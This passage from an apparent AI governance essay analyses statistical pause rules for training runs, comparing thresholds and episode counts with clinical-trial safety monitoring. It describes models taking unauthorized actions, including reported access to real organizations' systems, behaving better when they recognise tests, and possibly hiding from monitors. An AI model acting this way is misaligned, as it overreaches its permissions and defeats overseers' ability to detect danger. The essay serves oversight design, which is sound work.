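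Another weakness is that the board doesn't count serious actions from earlier reviews. A model with one serious action at every review would never trigger a pause, even though six in 1,800 episodes is more than three times the acceptable rate. The board could also pause the run when the total across reviews reaches five. For a model with the acceptable rate, this would raise the chance of a pause from 20% to less than 24%.

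### Choosing the threshold and the number of episodes

The board could reduce false alarms by requiring three serious actions before a pause, or miss fewer dangerous models by requiring only one. The table shows how these choices and the number of episodes affect both kinds of error.

| Episodes per review | Serious actions needed for a pause | Chance of missing a 1% rate at one review | Chance of pausing a 0.1% rate at least once in six reviews |
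|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 5% | 83% |
| 300 | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 300 | 3 | 42% | 2% |
| 600 | 4 | 15% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 2 | Under 0.1% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 3% | 2% |

With 300 episodes, any change that reduces one error increases the other. Running 1,000 episodes and pausing at five serious actions reduces both errors compared with the charter's rule, but requires more than three times as much testing. If the board ran 1,000 episodes and left the threshold at two, it would pause most acceptable runs. The threshold has to rise with the amount of data, as it does in *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, a protocol for testing a procedure that widens veins in people with multiple sclerosis. The protocol sets 4% as the highest acceptable rate of serious events. Two events trigger an alert when 13 to 27 patients have enrolled, but 16 are needed once there are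 about 300.

The longer each pause lasts, the more a false alarm delays the run. If each pause takes two weeks, pausing at one serious action would delay an acceptable 300-episode run by about 22 days on average, and pausing at two would delay it by about 3. Someone who applies the rule for unequal losses might accept the 22 days if they thought missing a danger would be bad enough. The term "false alarm" also understates the problem, because a rate of serious actions that is tolerable during monitored training may be far too high for release.

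The restart test involves the same trade-off. A model that still takes a serious action in 1% of episodes has a 5% chance of getting through 300 episodes without one, and a 10% chance of doing so at least once in two attempts. A model with a 0.1% rate has a 74% chance of passing in one attempt and a 93% chance in two. The developer's written explanation and the board's approval are partly meant to catch dangerous models that pass by luck.

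No practical number of episodes would reliably catch very rare events. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. At that rate, about one in 35,000, all six reviews together would have only a 5% chance of including one such incident. The comparison is rough because the charter's episodes would deliberately tempt the model. Under the charter, a single action that reaches another organization's systems therefore pauses the run, wherever it happens.

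### When the test results are misleading

Suppose a model takes serious unauthorized actions in 1% of its ordinary tasks but only 0.1% of test episodes, because it often recognizes a test and behaves better. The rule would then have only a 4% chance of pausing the run at any given review, and the run would have an 80% chance of passing all six.

Nothing in the test results would look wrong. The most likely total is one serious action in 1,800 episodes, so the analyst would conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.26%. The true rate in use is nearly four times that limit. More testing of the same kind would make the error worse. With 1,000 episodes and a threshold of five, the chance of a pause over six reviews falls from 20% to 2%, because the better rule measures the rate in testing more precisely, and that rate is lower than the rate in use.

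*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In AI testing, thoroughness also depends on whether the model knew it was being tested. If the model recognizes 90% of the 300 episodes as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 give the board useful evidence. The analyst could keep testing until there were 300 episodes that the model hadn't recognized as tests, which would take about 3,000 in all and restore the 80% chance of a pause. But this works only if the analyst can tell which tests the model recognized, and the model may not mention it in its written reasoning.

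A better safeguard is to check ordinary use as well. OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments in which its models use tools, so a developer can collect the necessary records. At each review, the analyst could apply the same pause rule to 300 randomly chosen ordinary tasks. If monitoring caught only half of the serious actions, the detected rate would be 0.5%, and the chance of a pause would be 44% at each review and 97% over six reviews. For a model with a 0.1% rate in both settings, the additional check would raise the chance of a false alarm from 20% to at most 36%, which seems acceptable.

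The extra reviews also need to use these records. A serious action during ordinary work would lead to an extra review, but if the board only ran another 300 test episodes, it would miss the problem again 96% of the time. It should investigate the action itself and look for others like it. If the rate in ordinary use is clearly higher than the rate in tests, the board should stop treating good test results as grounds for continuing. This safeguard is limited because some harm happens before the monitors detect it, and a model that behaves well in tests might also learn to hide from monitors.

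### Signs that the charter is failing

A developer could follow a charter like this on paper while it stopped having any effect on decisions. Outsiders can look for four signs:

- **The threshold or definition moves after a bad result.** An open change can be legitimate. In *Phase 2 trial of palbociclib and ganitumab*, a bone cancer trial, toxicity triggered the original stopping rule. The investigators introduced another through a protocol amendment, and their paper describes both. A change without a date or a reason is more worrying, as is a sudden fall in serious actions just after someone has rewritten the definition.
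- **Reports reach the board late.** *A pneumococcal controlled human infection model in Malawi*, a plan for a study that deliberately exposes volunteers to bacteria, requires staff to report serious events to the board within 24 hours and stops the research in the meantime. A developer should publish the time between the first log entry and the report to the board, because a growing delay could otherwise go unnoticed until a serious incident.
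- **Overrides come without explanations.** The developer may restart a run without publishing the board's advice, or give the same general reason every time, such as competition. An explanation should say what was wrong with the board's reasoning in that case.
- **Nobody uses the powers.** Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and they also warn about triggers written so that they never apply. A single run without a pause isn't suspicious, since a model with a 0.1% rate gets through six reviews 80% of the time. But ten such runs in a row would have only about a 10% chance of finishing without a pause. By then the models may be better than expected, or the tests may be unable to find anything. The board could check its reviewers by adding a few transcripts with known violations and seeing whether they notice.
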